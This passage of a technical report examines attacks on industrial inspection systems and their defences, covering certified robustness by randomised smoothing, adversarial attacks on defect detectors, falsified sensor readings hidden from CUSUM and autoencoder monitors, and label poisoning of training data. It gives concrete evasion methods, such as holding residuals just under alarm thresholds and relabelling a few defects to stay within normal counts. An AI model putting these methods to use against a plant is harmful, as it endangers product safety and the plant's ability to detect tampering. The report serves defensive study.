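Randomised smoothing gives a proof that holds against every attack within a certain distance, including adaptive ones. It builds a new classifier *g* from an existing model *f*. To classify an image, *g* makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

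Suppose *f* gives the most common answer with probability at least *p*A, and any other answer with probability at most *p*B. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, so the limit applies to the total change to the image, not to each pixel separately.

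When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Suppose there are two classes and we know only that *f* assigns a share *p*A of the old cloud to the original class. In the worst case, *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and all the copies it assigns to the other class lie on the side the attacker is moving towards. The share assigned to the original class after the shift is then Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − ‖δ‖/σ ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*A), which equals R when *p*B is 1 − *p*A.

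If σ = 0.25, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image alters each value by about 0.4 of one grey level.

By comparison, an attack that moves every value by 8 levels has a length of about 12, about 21 times the certified radius. An attacker who concentrates the change could move about 340 values by 8 levels each and stay within the radius. A sticker covering 1% of the picture would stay within the radius only if it changed the values underneath by no more than about 4 levels, which would make it nearly invisible.

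The certificate guarantees that no change smaller than R will alter the smoothed model's answer for this image. That answer can still be wrong, so a cracked housing classified as good can have a certificate too. The certificate doesn't apply to the original model *f*, so the plant has to run the smoothed version on the line. It also doesn't cover most stickers, a moved lamp or a stored picture of another housing, because these would change the image by far more than R.

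The probabilities are also estimates from a limited number of noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same answer, it takes about 690 copies to be 99.9% sure that *p*A is at least 0.99. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, measured 60 milliseconds per image for a steel-defect classifier on an ordinary processor. At that speed, 690 copies would take 41 seconds, but the housing line allows two seconds. Certifying a larger radius takes more copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 copies of each, at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per picture.

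Smoothing also makes the model less accurate. At σ = 0.25, the ImageNet model of Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of pictures correctly and certified correct answers for 49% at a radius of 0.5. When they raised σ to 1 to certify a radius of 3, accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of pictures had correct answers certified at that radius. On an inspection line, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or 64 grey levels, could hide a hairline crack. A higher-resolution camera should help, since larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears.

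The model also needs training on noisy images, so a plant can't just add smoothing to a product it has bought. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is 10% accurate. At the smallest radius listed, those methods certified 10% to 13% of images with ordinary training and 56% to 70% with training on noise.

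That paper's method makes certification almost ten times faster. *RRISE* instead trains a network to predict the votes and calibrates its predictions on a set of images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation than the full calculation. These shortcuts weaken the guarantee, which then holds for most images like those used in calibration, not for each image separately, and an attacker's image may not resemble the calibration images.

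*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by building networks whose output provably can't change faster than a set rate as the input changes. A separate line of work provides certificates against stickers. *MRCert* (2026), for example, uses masks, because a mask that covers the whole sticker removes everything the attacker controls from the model's input.

### Detectors that learn from good parts

Because defects are rare, many plants use an anomaly detector in place of a classifier. It learns almost entirely from good parts and gives each new image a score *S* that rises as the part looks less like them. The plant rejects anything above a threshold. To attack it, PGD follows the gradient of the score:

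xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + y · α · sign( ∇ₓ S(xₜ) ) )

Here *y* is −1 for a defective part, whose score the attacker wants to lower, and +1 for a good part, whose score the attacker wants to raise.

If the training set contains only good parts, standard adversarial training can only generate attacks that make good parts look defective. The model is therefore not trained against the more dangerous attack, which makes a defective part look good.

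PatchCore, a widely used detector, compares pieces of an image with stored pieces of good parts. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) tested it on MVTec-AD, which covers 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, such as bottles, screws and leather. The AUC here is the probability that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one. It was 99.1% on clean images, but an attack with a budget of 8 reduced it to 3.9%, almost completely reversing the ranking. Adversarial training on good parts raised this only to 14.3% and lowered the AUC on clean images to 92.3%.

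Their remedy is to create fake defects by finding the object in a picture of a good part, picking a tilted rectangle between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height, and distorting whatever is inside. Adversarial training then uses both the good parts and the fake defects. The detector scored 88.1% on clean MVTec-AD images and 71.1% under attack. On VisA, a similar collection with 12 categories, it scored 88.5% on clean images and 74.3% under attack, compared with 95.1% and 1.7% for PatchCore. The attacks were adaptive in that they followed the defended detector's own gradients for 1,000 steps. The strongest of several other attacks lowered the MVTec-AD score only slightly further, to 69.2%.

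Mirzaei and colleagues also train on fake defects, discarding any that a separate model classifies as normal. With a budget of only 2, their detector averaged 89.1% on clean MVTec-AD images and 75.1% under attack. Without the fake defects, it averaged 57.6% and 10.8%. Its scores under attack ranged from 99.5% on metal grids to 36.4% on screws.

The published result for carpet looks wrong because the AUC rises under attack, from 60.7% to 84.9%. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so a competent attack should never help the detector. Either the attack failed on carpet or the table contains an error, and the true average under attack is probably lower than the published 75.1%.

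### Defending a detector with four reference images

A plant that has just launched a product may have only a handful of images of it. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) studies detectors that need one to eight images of good parts. These detectors use DINOv2, a vision foundation model, which is a general-purpose network trained on a very large image collection. DINOv2 divides each image into 1,024 small squares and describes each square with 384 numbers. The detector stores the descriptions from the images of good parts. For a new part, it measures how far each square's description is from the most similar stored one. The anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of those distances, so about ten unusual squares are enough to raise it.

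This design is awkward to attack because the most similar stored square can change with every small alteration, which makes the gradient change abruptly. The researchers therefore trained a small network, DistanceProbe, to predict the distances, and ran 20 steps of PGD through this network. They gave the attacker 50 extra images of good parts to train it.

Their defence has two parts, and neither retrains DINOv2. PatchShift makes eight views of the image, seven of them cropped with a random shift of up to 7 pixels, and takes the median result for each location. The attacker's pattern depends on where DINOv2 places its grid, so shifting the image weakens the pattern's effect. FeaturePurifier is a small network that cleans the descriptions DINOv2 produces. It is trained on noisy and attacked copies of the reference images to restore the original descriptions and leave clean ones unchanged.

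With four reference images, the AUC scores were as follows.

| Test | MVTec-AD, undefended | MVTec-AD, defended | VisA, undefended | VisA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 97.5% | 97.7% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| Budget 8, attack ignores the defence | 25.8% | 76.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% |
| Budget 8, adaptive attack | – | 67.1% | – | 62.5% |
| Budget 16, attack ignores the defence | – | 67.0% | – | 54.3% |

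The researchers also tried a budget of 2 but show the result only on a graph, between the scores for 0 and 8.

The defence barely reduces performance on clean images, and the adaptive attack is a serious test because it computed gradients through FeaturePurifier and averaged them over ten random shifts. It may not have been the strongest possible attack, though, because on VisA it did slightly less damage than the attack that ignored the defence. Under the adaptive attack, the defence also loses its apparent advantage over *PatchGuard* on MVTec-AD. Khan and Krawczyk's defence scored 76.2% against the attack that ignored it but 67.1% against the adaptive one, slightly below the 68.3% they got when they re-ran *PatchGuard* under attack. On VisA, *PatchGuard* was clearly better, at 75.8%, though it needs a full set of training images.

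An AUC of 67% means that in about a third of pairs of one good and one defective part, the model rates the good part as more suspicious. No plant could use a model with that error rate to reject parts automatically. The test is harsh in one respect, because it alters both good and defective parts. An attacker who only wants defective parts accepted would leave the good ones alone, which would probably damage the ranking less.

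FeaturePurifier contributes much more than PatchShift to detecting defects. Under the attack that ignored the defence, FeaturePurifier alone scored 78.4% on MVTec-AD, slightly more than the two parts together, while PatchShift alone scored 53.7%. Adding PatchShift mainly helps the detector locate the defect. The defended score on MVTec-AD rose from 65.1% with one reference image to 82.6% with eight. Larger versions of DINOv2 performed worse.

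With a single reference image, the defended detector scored 99.7% on leather under attack but only 27% on screws and 33% on hazelnuts. Those are the two MVTec-AD categories whose parts lie at any angle, so a line where every housing sits in the same position may be easier to defend.

The defence appears much stronger against attacks that limit the total change to the image, scoring 93.6% on MVTec-AD and 84.3% on VisA. But the limit was only 0.25, which on images of this size is less than a tenth of a grey level per value. An attacker at the gateway can change far more than that, so these scores give little indication of how well the defence would work there.

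### Stickers, lighting and poor images

All these anomaly detection tests changed pixels in stored images. Khan and Krawczyk leave physical changes to future work, and the other two studies didn't test them either. The survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues lists dozens of physical attacks that use stickers, printed patches, projected light and sound, but these target general image classifiers, traffic signs, people and vehicles. The evidence on how a sticker would affect a defended inspection model is only indirect.

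*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test in which researchers printed a patch that hides people from a detector and filmed it with a phone. The detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, rose from 60% close to the patch to 85% at nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the attack. An inspection camera sits close to the part, which favours the attacker, but a plant can choose a bright lamp. Two defences that find and suppress patches, LGS and NAPGuard, worked on the printed version. A third, PAD, had done well on digital images but misclassified people as patches in this test and removed them. The equivalent failure on the housing line would be to misclassify a crack as a sticker and erase it from the image. A patch designed to get past LGS or NAPGuard might work better against them than this one did.

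Two studies from 2026 tested undefended models on steel defects. In *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered pixels by up to a set limit, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. At the highest limit, average precision fell from 0.81 to 0.59 for fine surface cracks and from 0.88 to 0.78 for scratches. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, a limit of 0.20 is 51 grey levels. PatchCore's performance collapsed at 8, so these mild losses probably reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. The study barely describes the attack and does not indicate that it was adaptive.

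Jiang and colleagues studied attacks that exploit image transparency. Some image files store how see-through each pixel is, and many models ignore that layer while viewing software uses it. They made a file that people saw as a screw thread and models classified as a cat. A plant can block this attack by converting every image to greyscale or colour without a transparency layer before a model or a person sees it.

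Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya degraded their steel images artificially but did not choose the changes to fool the model. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 87.8% with mild degradation and to below 40% with stronger degradation. Their system sends a part to a person whenever the model's confidence is below 90% or its top two answers are close. On clean test images, this rule caught both of the model's errors but left only 12% of parts for the model to decide alone. The rule would give little protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can keep running PGD until the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

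## Detecting false sensor readings

If an attacker alters only the picture of a cracked housing, a low cavity pressure in the moulding machine's records may still reveal the defect. If the attacker also falsifies the readings, the false values have to fit physical relations that the plant can check.

### Physical relations between readings

The simplest check is a second sensor. If two thermometers in the nozzle normally agree to within a degree and one suddenly reads 15 degrees lower, at least one of them is wrong. Conservation laws connect sensors that measure different things. If the screw injects 12 grams of plastic, for example, the housing and scraps should together weigh about 12 grams. Machine dynamics limit how fast a correct reading can change. A heavy steel barrel can't cool by 20 degrees in two seconds. Readings should also respond to commands. If the controller runs a heater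 at full power for several minutes and the reported temperature stays flat, something is wrong with the heater, the sensor or the report.

Control engineers often summarise such relations in two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + B·uₖ

yₖ = C·xₖ + D·uₖ

Here *x* is the physical state of the machine at step *k*, *u* is the set of commands and *y* is the set of sensor readings. A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how commands change it. C and D describe how the state and the commands, respectively, affect the readings. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) uses these equations to define what a detector can check. Readings from the same moment should be compatible (spatial consistency), each should follow from what came before (temporal consistency), and each sensor should keep its usual average, spread and noise (statistical consistency).

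An attacker who controls every sensor can replay a recording of normal operation. The recording will pass most of these checks, except perhaps at the start and end, where the recorded values may not join up with the real ones.

### From a residual to an alarm

A detector turns these relations into a number by predicting each reading. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one:

rₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

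If the model predicts a cavity pressure of 400 bar and the sensor reads 400.8, the residual is 0.8 bar. The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit. That limit must be high enough to allow for ordinary noise, so an attacker who keeps each residual just below it can falsify readings indefinitely without triggering the alarm.

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, catches smaller errors that persist. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero:

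Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − δ)

At each step, the detector adds the size of the residual to a running total and subtracts an allowance δ (here a detector setting, not the attacker's change to an image). It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ. In *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), δ is just large enough to stop the total from growing steadily when there is no attack, and the total resets to zero after an alarm.

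Suppose δ is 0.5 bar and τ is 5 bar. A constant residual of 0.8 bar adds 0.3 at each step, so the total first exceeds τ after 17 steps, which sets off the alarm. With one reading per housing, that takes 34 seconds. A constant residual of 0.5 bar adds nothing, so it never raises an alarm. The plant could lower δ to catch it, but if genuine residuals average 0.4 bar in size, any δ below 0.4 will produce false alarms. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) uses past residuals to choose both settings.

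An attacker who knows the settings can also introduce a single residual of 5.5 bar, which raises the total to exactly 5 without exceeding τ, and then hold the residual at 0.5 to keep the total there. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check for long runs of errors on one side of the prediction, which are suspicious because genuine errors fall on both sides. The attacker then has to mix in errors of the opposite sign, though these can be tiny.

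A slow attack can also escape detection because of how the model makes its predictions. Suppose the attacker raises the reported pressure by 0.1 bar with each housing. A model that predicts each reading from the previous one is never wrong by more than 0.1 bar, so after 100 housings the reported pressure is 10 bar too high and no alarm has sounded. A model that predicts pressure from the screw position and melt temperature, which the attacker has not altered, is wrong by 0.1 bar, then 0.2, then 0.3. Its total passes 5 at the fifteenth housing, when the reported pressure is only 1.5 bar too high.

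### Sources of the prediction

Engineers can write the prediction equations themselves and fit the constants to normal data. A digital twin is a model of a particular machine or plant that runs alongside it and takes in its live data. It can use equations, learned models or both. The survey *Digital Twin AI* (2026) describes a defence for manufacturing systems that uses both to distinguish expected anomalies from cyberattacks.

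Other detectors learn entirely from recorded data. An autoencoder reconstructs sensor readings much as it does images, and a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual combination of readings. Forecasting networks predict the next readings from recent ones. The newest option is a foundation model for time series, which may need no training at the plant.

| Approach | What it captures | What it needs | Where it fails |
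|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equations | Known relations, such as conservation of mass | An engineer who understands the process, and some normal data | Effects missing from the equations, or attackers who preserve the relations |
| Digital twin | The expected state of one machine | Live data and regular refitting | After a change of machine or product, or when it adjusts itself to false readings |
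| Autoencoder | Which readings normally occur together | A long record of normal operation | New but legitimate conditions, or attackers who correct the most suspicious readings |
| Forecasting network | How readings normally follow one another | A long record of normal operation | Slow changes that it learns to follow |
| Time-series foundation model | General patterns from other data | Little or no plant data | Contradictions between sensors, if it treats each one separately |

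### Tests on water plants

Most public tests of these detectors use data from water systems. The best-known dataset comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized, six-stage treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset records 24 sensors and 27 actuator states every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and researchers launched 36 attacks over the last four. Researchers typically train detectors on the normal week and test whether they can detect the attacks.

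Sarfraz and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared published detectors with much simpler ones on this data. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that belong to attacks) with recall (the share of attack readings that the detector flags). Checking whether each reading stayed within its normal range scored 0.231, hardly better than flagging everything. Principal component analysis (PCA) scored 0.833, while the best published deep-learning model in the comparison scored 0.810. PCA finds the main patterns in which the readings rise and fall together, then measures how much of each new set of readings those patterns can't reproduce. It also beat the published models on data from WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university. A plant should therefore try PCA before paying for a more complicated detector.

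Uray, Messineo and Huber (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, applied the foundation model TimesFM to SWaT without training it on the plant's data. They tried forecasting each sensor separately and feeding the model's internal representations to standard outlier detectors. They judged both methods unsuitable for finding anomalies across many sensors, but promising for detecting when a series changes.

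Training on labelled attacks helps models detect some attacks. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), models trained this way clearly detected a short SWaT anomaly that two unsupervised models barely detected. Both kinds of model missed another anomaly whose behaviour was unlike anything in the training labels.

*Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) detects attacks with a digital twin and doesn't need labelled attacks. Delays and lost data always cause small mismatches between a twin and its plant, so the detector learns the normal pattern of mismatch and raises an alarm when a different pattern persists. It reached up to 98% detection reliability on SWaT with a false alarm rate below 2%.

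A detector with an excellent score can still raise many false alarms. *ASTRO* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.99 on SWaT, but the model also flagged about 20,000 of the 496,800 seconds in the log of normal operation, or roughly an hour of alarms a day. The flagged seconds may have come in long runs, which would be less disruptive than thousands of separate alarms, but few operators would tolerate either.

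Researchers can use water data to test whether false readings contradict true ones and whether an attacker can hide the contradiction, but the data are a poor guide to false alarms in a factory. SWaT treats water continuously, while a moulding machine repeats a short cycle and regularly switches to other moulds and resins. A detector that averages over five minutes may be fast enough for a large tank, but the housing line makes 150 parts in that time. Sarfraz and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark altogether because it is flawed and unreliable.

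### Inflated scores

Published results on SWaT are also hard to compare. A transformer scored 0.959 in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), while a basic transformer scored 0.787 in tests by Sarfraz and colleagues. The models differed, but choices about data and scoring can easily produce a gap of this size.

The most notorious scoring method is point adjustment. If a detector flags even one reading during an attack, the scorer counts every reading in that attack as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which this raises the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the detector.

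Point adjustment can give random guessing a high F1 score. Suppose a detector flags 1% of readings at random, and each attack lasts 600 readings. The chance of at least one hit during an attack is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%, so recall after adjustment is almost perfect. If attacks make up 12% of the data, as they do in SWaT, precision is about 93% and the F1 score is about 0.96. At one reading a second, the same detector would raise more than 800 false alarms on a day without attacks.

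*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed that random scores could match leading methods when point adjustment was used. Sarfraz and colleagues found the same on SWaT, where random guessing scored 0.963 with point adjustment, higher than all seven published methods they compared, but 0.218 without it.

*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the adjustment on the grounds that operators care whether the detector noticed an incident, not how many readings it flagged. That's reasonable, but operators also care how often they have to investigate false alarms. A fair score would count attacks detected and false alarms per day, and report the delay before each detection.

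Researchers have since proposed several replacements. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them using detectors with no skill, on six benchmarks that did not include SWaT. None of the replacements was easy to game with a single run, but some were vulnerable when someone could run a random detector several times and report only the best result. With three attempts, guessing scored nearly as well on affiliation-F1 as the best real detector on a quarter of the series in the main benchmark. On measures based on the ROC curve, including the AUC, this took 9 to 11 attempts. Measures based on precision and recall were mostly resistant to this, so a plant comparing products should ask for those, and for the number of runs behind each figure.

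### Hiding an attack with a few sensors

The attackers in the tests so far disturb the process without trying to fool the detector. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied attackers who also falsify readings to hide the disturbance. They used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, and 82 sensors from WADI. The target was an autoencoder that raises an alarm when the average squared error across all its inputs is too high.

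The researchers compared three ways to hide an attack from the detector. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. An attacker with a copy of the detector can find the reading with the largest error, try other values within its normal range, and repeat until the average error falls below the threshold. The third attacker, who knows only that the plant uses this general kind of detector, records normal readings and trains their own autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

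The table shows the detector's recall when the attacker could alter everything and when they could alter only the sensors connected to one controller.

| Method of hiding | BATADAL, all sensors | BATADAL, one controller | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Replay | 0% | 36% | 7% | 64% |
| Copy of the detector | 14% | 34% | 7% | 12% |
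| Attacker's own autoencoder | 14% | 34% | 31% | 36% |

Replay works best for an attacker who controls all the readings, and it needs no computation. With partial control it is unreliable, because the recorded readings may contradict the genuine ones. When the researchers replayed other selections of the 43 BATADAL variables, the detector caught more of the attack than it did without concealment, unless the attacker controlled about 40 variables.

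The other two methods avoid most of these contradictions. On WADI, altering 4 of the 82 sensors cut recall from 68% to 12%. The third attacker doesn't need much data either. With full control of the WADI sensors and 16 hours of recordings, they reduced recall to 24%.

Erba and colleagues also ran the attacks live on the WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five disturbances when nobody hid them, but none when the attacker used either of the two newer methods with full control of the readings. The attacker's autoencoder needed about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings, well within the 10 seconds between the sets the detector took.

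Averaging errors across sensors probably makes it easier for an attacker to hide false readings. One sensor with a huge error can push the average over the threshold, and correcting that sensor brings the average back down, even if several others still look slightly wrong. A separate CUSUM for each sensor would keep those smaller errors visible. Sending a few important readings by a different route would also help, because an intruder at the gateway couldn't change them. So would authenticating readings, where the devices support it.

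Some attackers don't need a model. Erba and Tippenhauer attacked four detectors from security conferences, and three were vulnerable to very simple fake readings. One learned the normal behaviour of a single SWaT tank-level sensor. Its recall fell from 63% to 6% when the attacker reported the sensor's average value. Another checked rules that connected sensors and actuators, and its recall fell from 47% to 0.05% when the attacker held all the readings constant. Many of its rules applied only when something changed, so a plant that seemed to have stopped broke none of them. A person would quickly notice the constant readings, and a check for real sensor noise would also detect them.

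The plant can also test its sensors actively through physical watermarking, in which the controller adds small random variations to its commands and checks that the readings respond. If an attacker replays old readings, they won't contain the current variations. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that a watermark strong enough to detect attacks may disturb the process too much, especially in a safety-critical system. On the housing line, varying the injection pressure might cause the defects that the plant is trying to prevent.

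### Predicted machine life

False readings can also corrupt predictive maintenance, which estimates how long a machine will run before it fails. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested defences for these estimates on a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines. An attacker could make a healthy engine look close to failure, causing an unnecessary repair, or make a failing one look healthy.

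One check for false readings relies on the fact that, without a repair, a machine's remaining life can't increase, and each cycle of use should reduce it by no more than one cycle. If an engine had 80 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 70 now, so an estimate of 15 or 110 suggests a false reading. The check takes the last 30 estimates it accepted, adjusts each for the cycles run since it was made, and compares the new estimate with their median. If the new estimate is too far from the median, the check sends it to a person.

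In the first test, one fixed pattern of false readings made 70% of healthy cases look close to failure when there was no defence. An outlier detector using the Mahalanobis distance stopped all of these errors, adversarial training cut them to 3.7% and the physical check cut them to 0.6%. When the attacker could adapt to each defence, the attack succeeded in 50.4% of healthy cases against the outlier detector and 48.5% against adversarial training, but only 4.6% against the physical check. The physical check sent 2.7% of unattacked cases to a person.

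It also blocked every attempt to make a failing engine look healthy. A simple limit on the range of estimates left 15% of failing cases open to this attack, because a long remaining life is a normal estimate for some engines.

These are the strongest results against an adaptive attacker in this area, but they depend on a quantity that moves in only one direction. Wear on a cutting tool might qualify, but melt temperature doesn't because it can legitimately rise or fall. The plant also has to reset the history after every repair, or the check will flag a newly overhauled machine's readings as an attack.

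### Attack, wear or a new product

A residual shows that a measurement and a prediction disagree, but not which is wrong or why. Its pattern over time can help identify the cause. Wear usually produces a slow drift in one sensor. Miscalibration often appears as a constant offset that begins after a maintenance visit, and a reference instrument can confirm it. A product change shifts many residuals at once, at a time that matches the production schedule. An attack may begin abruptly on several sensors that share a gateway, or repeat noise from an earlier recording. An attacker can also imitate a slow drift in one sensor, and the readings alone may then not distinguish the attack from wear.

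Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, measured how well a classifier could tell whether instruments were normal, faulty, affected by weather or under attack. They simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and used a digital twin to check 12 physical relations, including whether the flow from the wells matched the flow in the shared pipe. The classifier used the residuals from these checks.

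The classifier detected attacks after a median of 1.7 hours, compared with 7.3 hours for faults. It correctly identified only 42% of attacks when the alarm first went off, and 73% six hours later. The physical relations were essential, because the average F1 score across the four classes fell from 0.82 to 0.58 without any twin. The classifier still recognised only about half of the windows with slowly drifting sensors as faults, partly because the simulator made some faults and attacks almost identical.

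A more knowledgeable attacker altered the readings of seven sensors together to keep the physical relations between them nearly intact. The system detected 45% of these manipulations but identified only 2% as attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues suspect that it detected even 45% because their simulated attacker ignored the equipment's warm-up time.

A product change might affect the system much as a change of site did in the same study. When the researchers moved the system to a new simulated site without adjusting it, false alarms rose from about one every 37 days to one every two days, and it labelled every alarm an attack. Refitting the twin to normal data from 60 three-day runs at the new site restored its performance. The instruments reported only every ten minutes, so those 180 days of operation produced about 26,000 sets of readings, which the housing line would collect in less than 15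 hours. A factory might therefore be able to refit its twin fairly quickly after a changeover, provided those hours covered enough of the normal variation and it was sure that nobody was falsifying the readings during that time.

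## Finding poisoned examples in training data

The images used to train an inspection model also need protection from tampering. A poisoned example does its damage weeks after it arrives, in every copy of the model, but the plant has far more than two seconds to look for it.

### How poison reaches the model

On the housing line, the label is probably the easiest thing to attack. A disgruntled inspector, or anyone with the inspector's password, can mark cracked housings "good" without altering an image. A plant that sends its images to an outside labelling firm has to trust that firm's staff too. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) lists bribing or infiltrating such a firm as one method of attack. Another is to upload a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle, or to host a fake copy of a genuine one. A supplier that contributes images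 of its own parts can alter the images, the labels or both.

Automatic retraining lets an attacker poison the data without access to the image store. The plant's inspectors label only borderline images. If the other images keep the model's own verdict, an attacker who gets a cracked housing past the model with a confident "good" also adds it to the next training set as an example of a good part. Detectors that retrain on sensor readings have the same weakness, which Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) studied in industrial control systems in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that such studies leave open what happens when the original recording of "normal" operation was already contaminated.

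Robots that learn by copying demonstrations are also vulnerable. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the attacker puts an object in a part of the workspace that the task doesn't use, and edits only one segment of the demonstrated motion so that the task fails but the arm can still physically carry out the motion. A robot trained on a mixture of clean and edited demonstrations may then fail whenever the object is there.

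### Wrong labels in steel inspection

The most direct evidence from manufacturing is *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), by researchers at NTNU in Norway and VTT in Finland. They used a popular object detection model and an image dataset from industrial steel production. An object detector draws a box around each defect and classifies it by type, so an attacker can target the box, the classification or both. The researchers poisoned either the images or the labels to make the model misjudge how critical a defect was, get its size wrong or miss it.

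Poisoning the labels could cause the model to make large errors in estimating both size and criticality, with less than 12% of the training data compromised. Poisoning the images had little effect on accuracy, even with more than half of the images in a class altered. The published summary mentions no defence.

The difference makes sense because a box of the wrong size teaches the model the wrong size, while a somewhat altered image with a correct box still teaches it mostly the right thing. But the result doesn't show that altered images are harmless, because a test of ordinary accuracy can miss a backdoor. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military object detectors, planted backdoors using patches in the training images, though this required poisoning a large share of the data. Neither specialised poison detectors nor anomaly detectors from industrial inspection found the patches reliably.

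Twelve per cent is also a lot of labels. In a set of 1,000 images it would be 120, which suggests more a compromised labelling account than a few careful edits. An attacker with a narrower aim may need to change far fewer.

### Six missing defects

Suppose 2% of the housings are normally defective. A batch of 1,000 new images should then contain 20 defects. If parts fail independently of one another, the standard deviation is

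√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

An attacker who relabels six of the 20 defects as good changes 0.6% of all the labels but 30% of the defect labels. The defect count drops to 14, which is only 1.4 standard deviations low, and about one in ten correctly labeled batches would have a count at least that low.

A plant that wants few false alarms might investigate only when the defect count falls more than three standard deviations below normal, to six or fewer. The attacker could then relabel 13 of the 20 without triggering an investigation. Real defects also tend to come in runs, when a heater fails or a mould gets dirty, so the true standard deviation is probably larger than 4.4, which would let the attacker relabel even more.

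Counting over a longer period helps if the attack continues. Over ten such batches the plant expects 200 defects with a standard deviation of 14, so a count of 140 is 4.3 standard deviations low. That would justify an investigation, but an improved mould that cut the defect rate to 1.4% would produce the same count.

With a batch this small, the best defence may be a second inspector. Rechecking all 986 images labelled "good" takes about 82 minutes at five seconds each. Checking a random 100 has a 47% chance of including at least one of the six poisoned images, and if it finds only one, the wrong label looks like an honest mistake. Nobody can recheck 43,200 images a day, so larger collections need a program to choose which images a person should check.

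### Comparing labels with images

A label-consistency check trains a model on some of the data and compares its predictions with the labels on the rest. The plant repeats this, holding out different data each time, until every image has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Confident Learning, a standard version, calculates the model's typical probability for each label across the images carrying that label. It flags an image labelled "good" if the model's probability for "defective" exceeds the typical value for images labelled "defective".

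Comparing a model's predictions with the labels works when wrong labels are too few or too scattered for the model to learn them. If someone has labelled nearly every housing with a certain kind of hairline crack as good, the model learns that such cracks are good, and its predictions agree with the false labels.

A nearest-neighbour check doesn't need to train a classifier. It turns each image into an embedding, finds the *k* most similar images, and computes

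d = (number of those *k* images with a different label) / *k*

A value above one half means that most of the lookalikes carry another label. The check relies on images of the same kind being close together and mostly labelled correctly. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reported that it found nearly all the poison from two leading attacks and removed few clean images.

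When a defect is rare, the check can flag correct labels and pass false ones. Suppose a batch has five housings with the same type of crack, and an attacker has relabelled three of them as good. With *k* = 20, each cracked housing has at most four cracked neighbours, and the other 16 are ordinary good parts. A relabelled housing disagrees with only two of its 20 neighbours, so it scores 0.10 and passes. A correctly labelled cracked housing disagrees with 19 and scores 0.95. Automatically deleting everything that scores above 0.5 would remove the two correct labels and keep the three false ones. Even with *k* = 4, the correct labels score higher, at 0.75 against 0.50.

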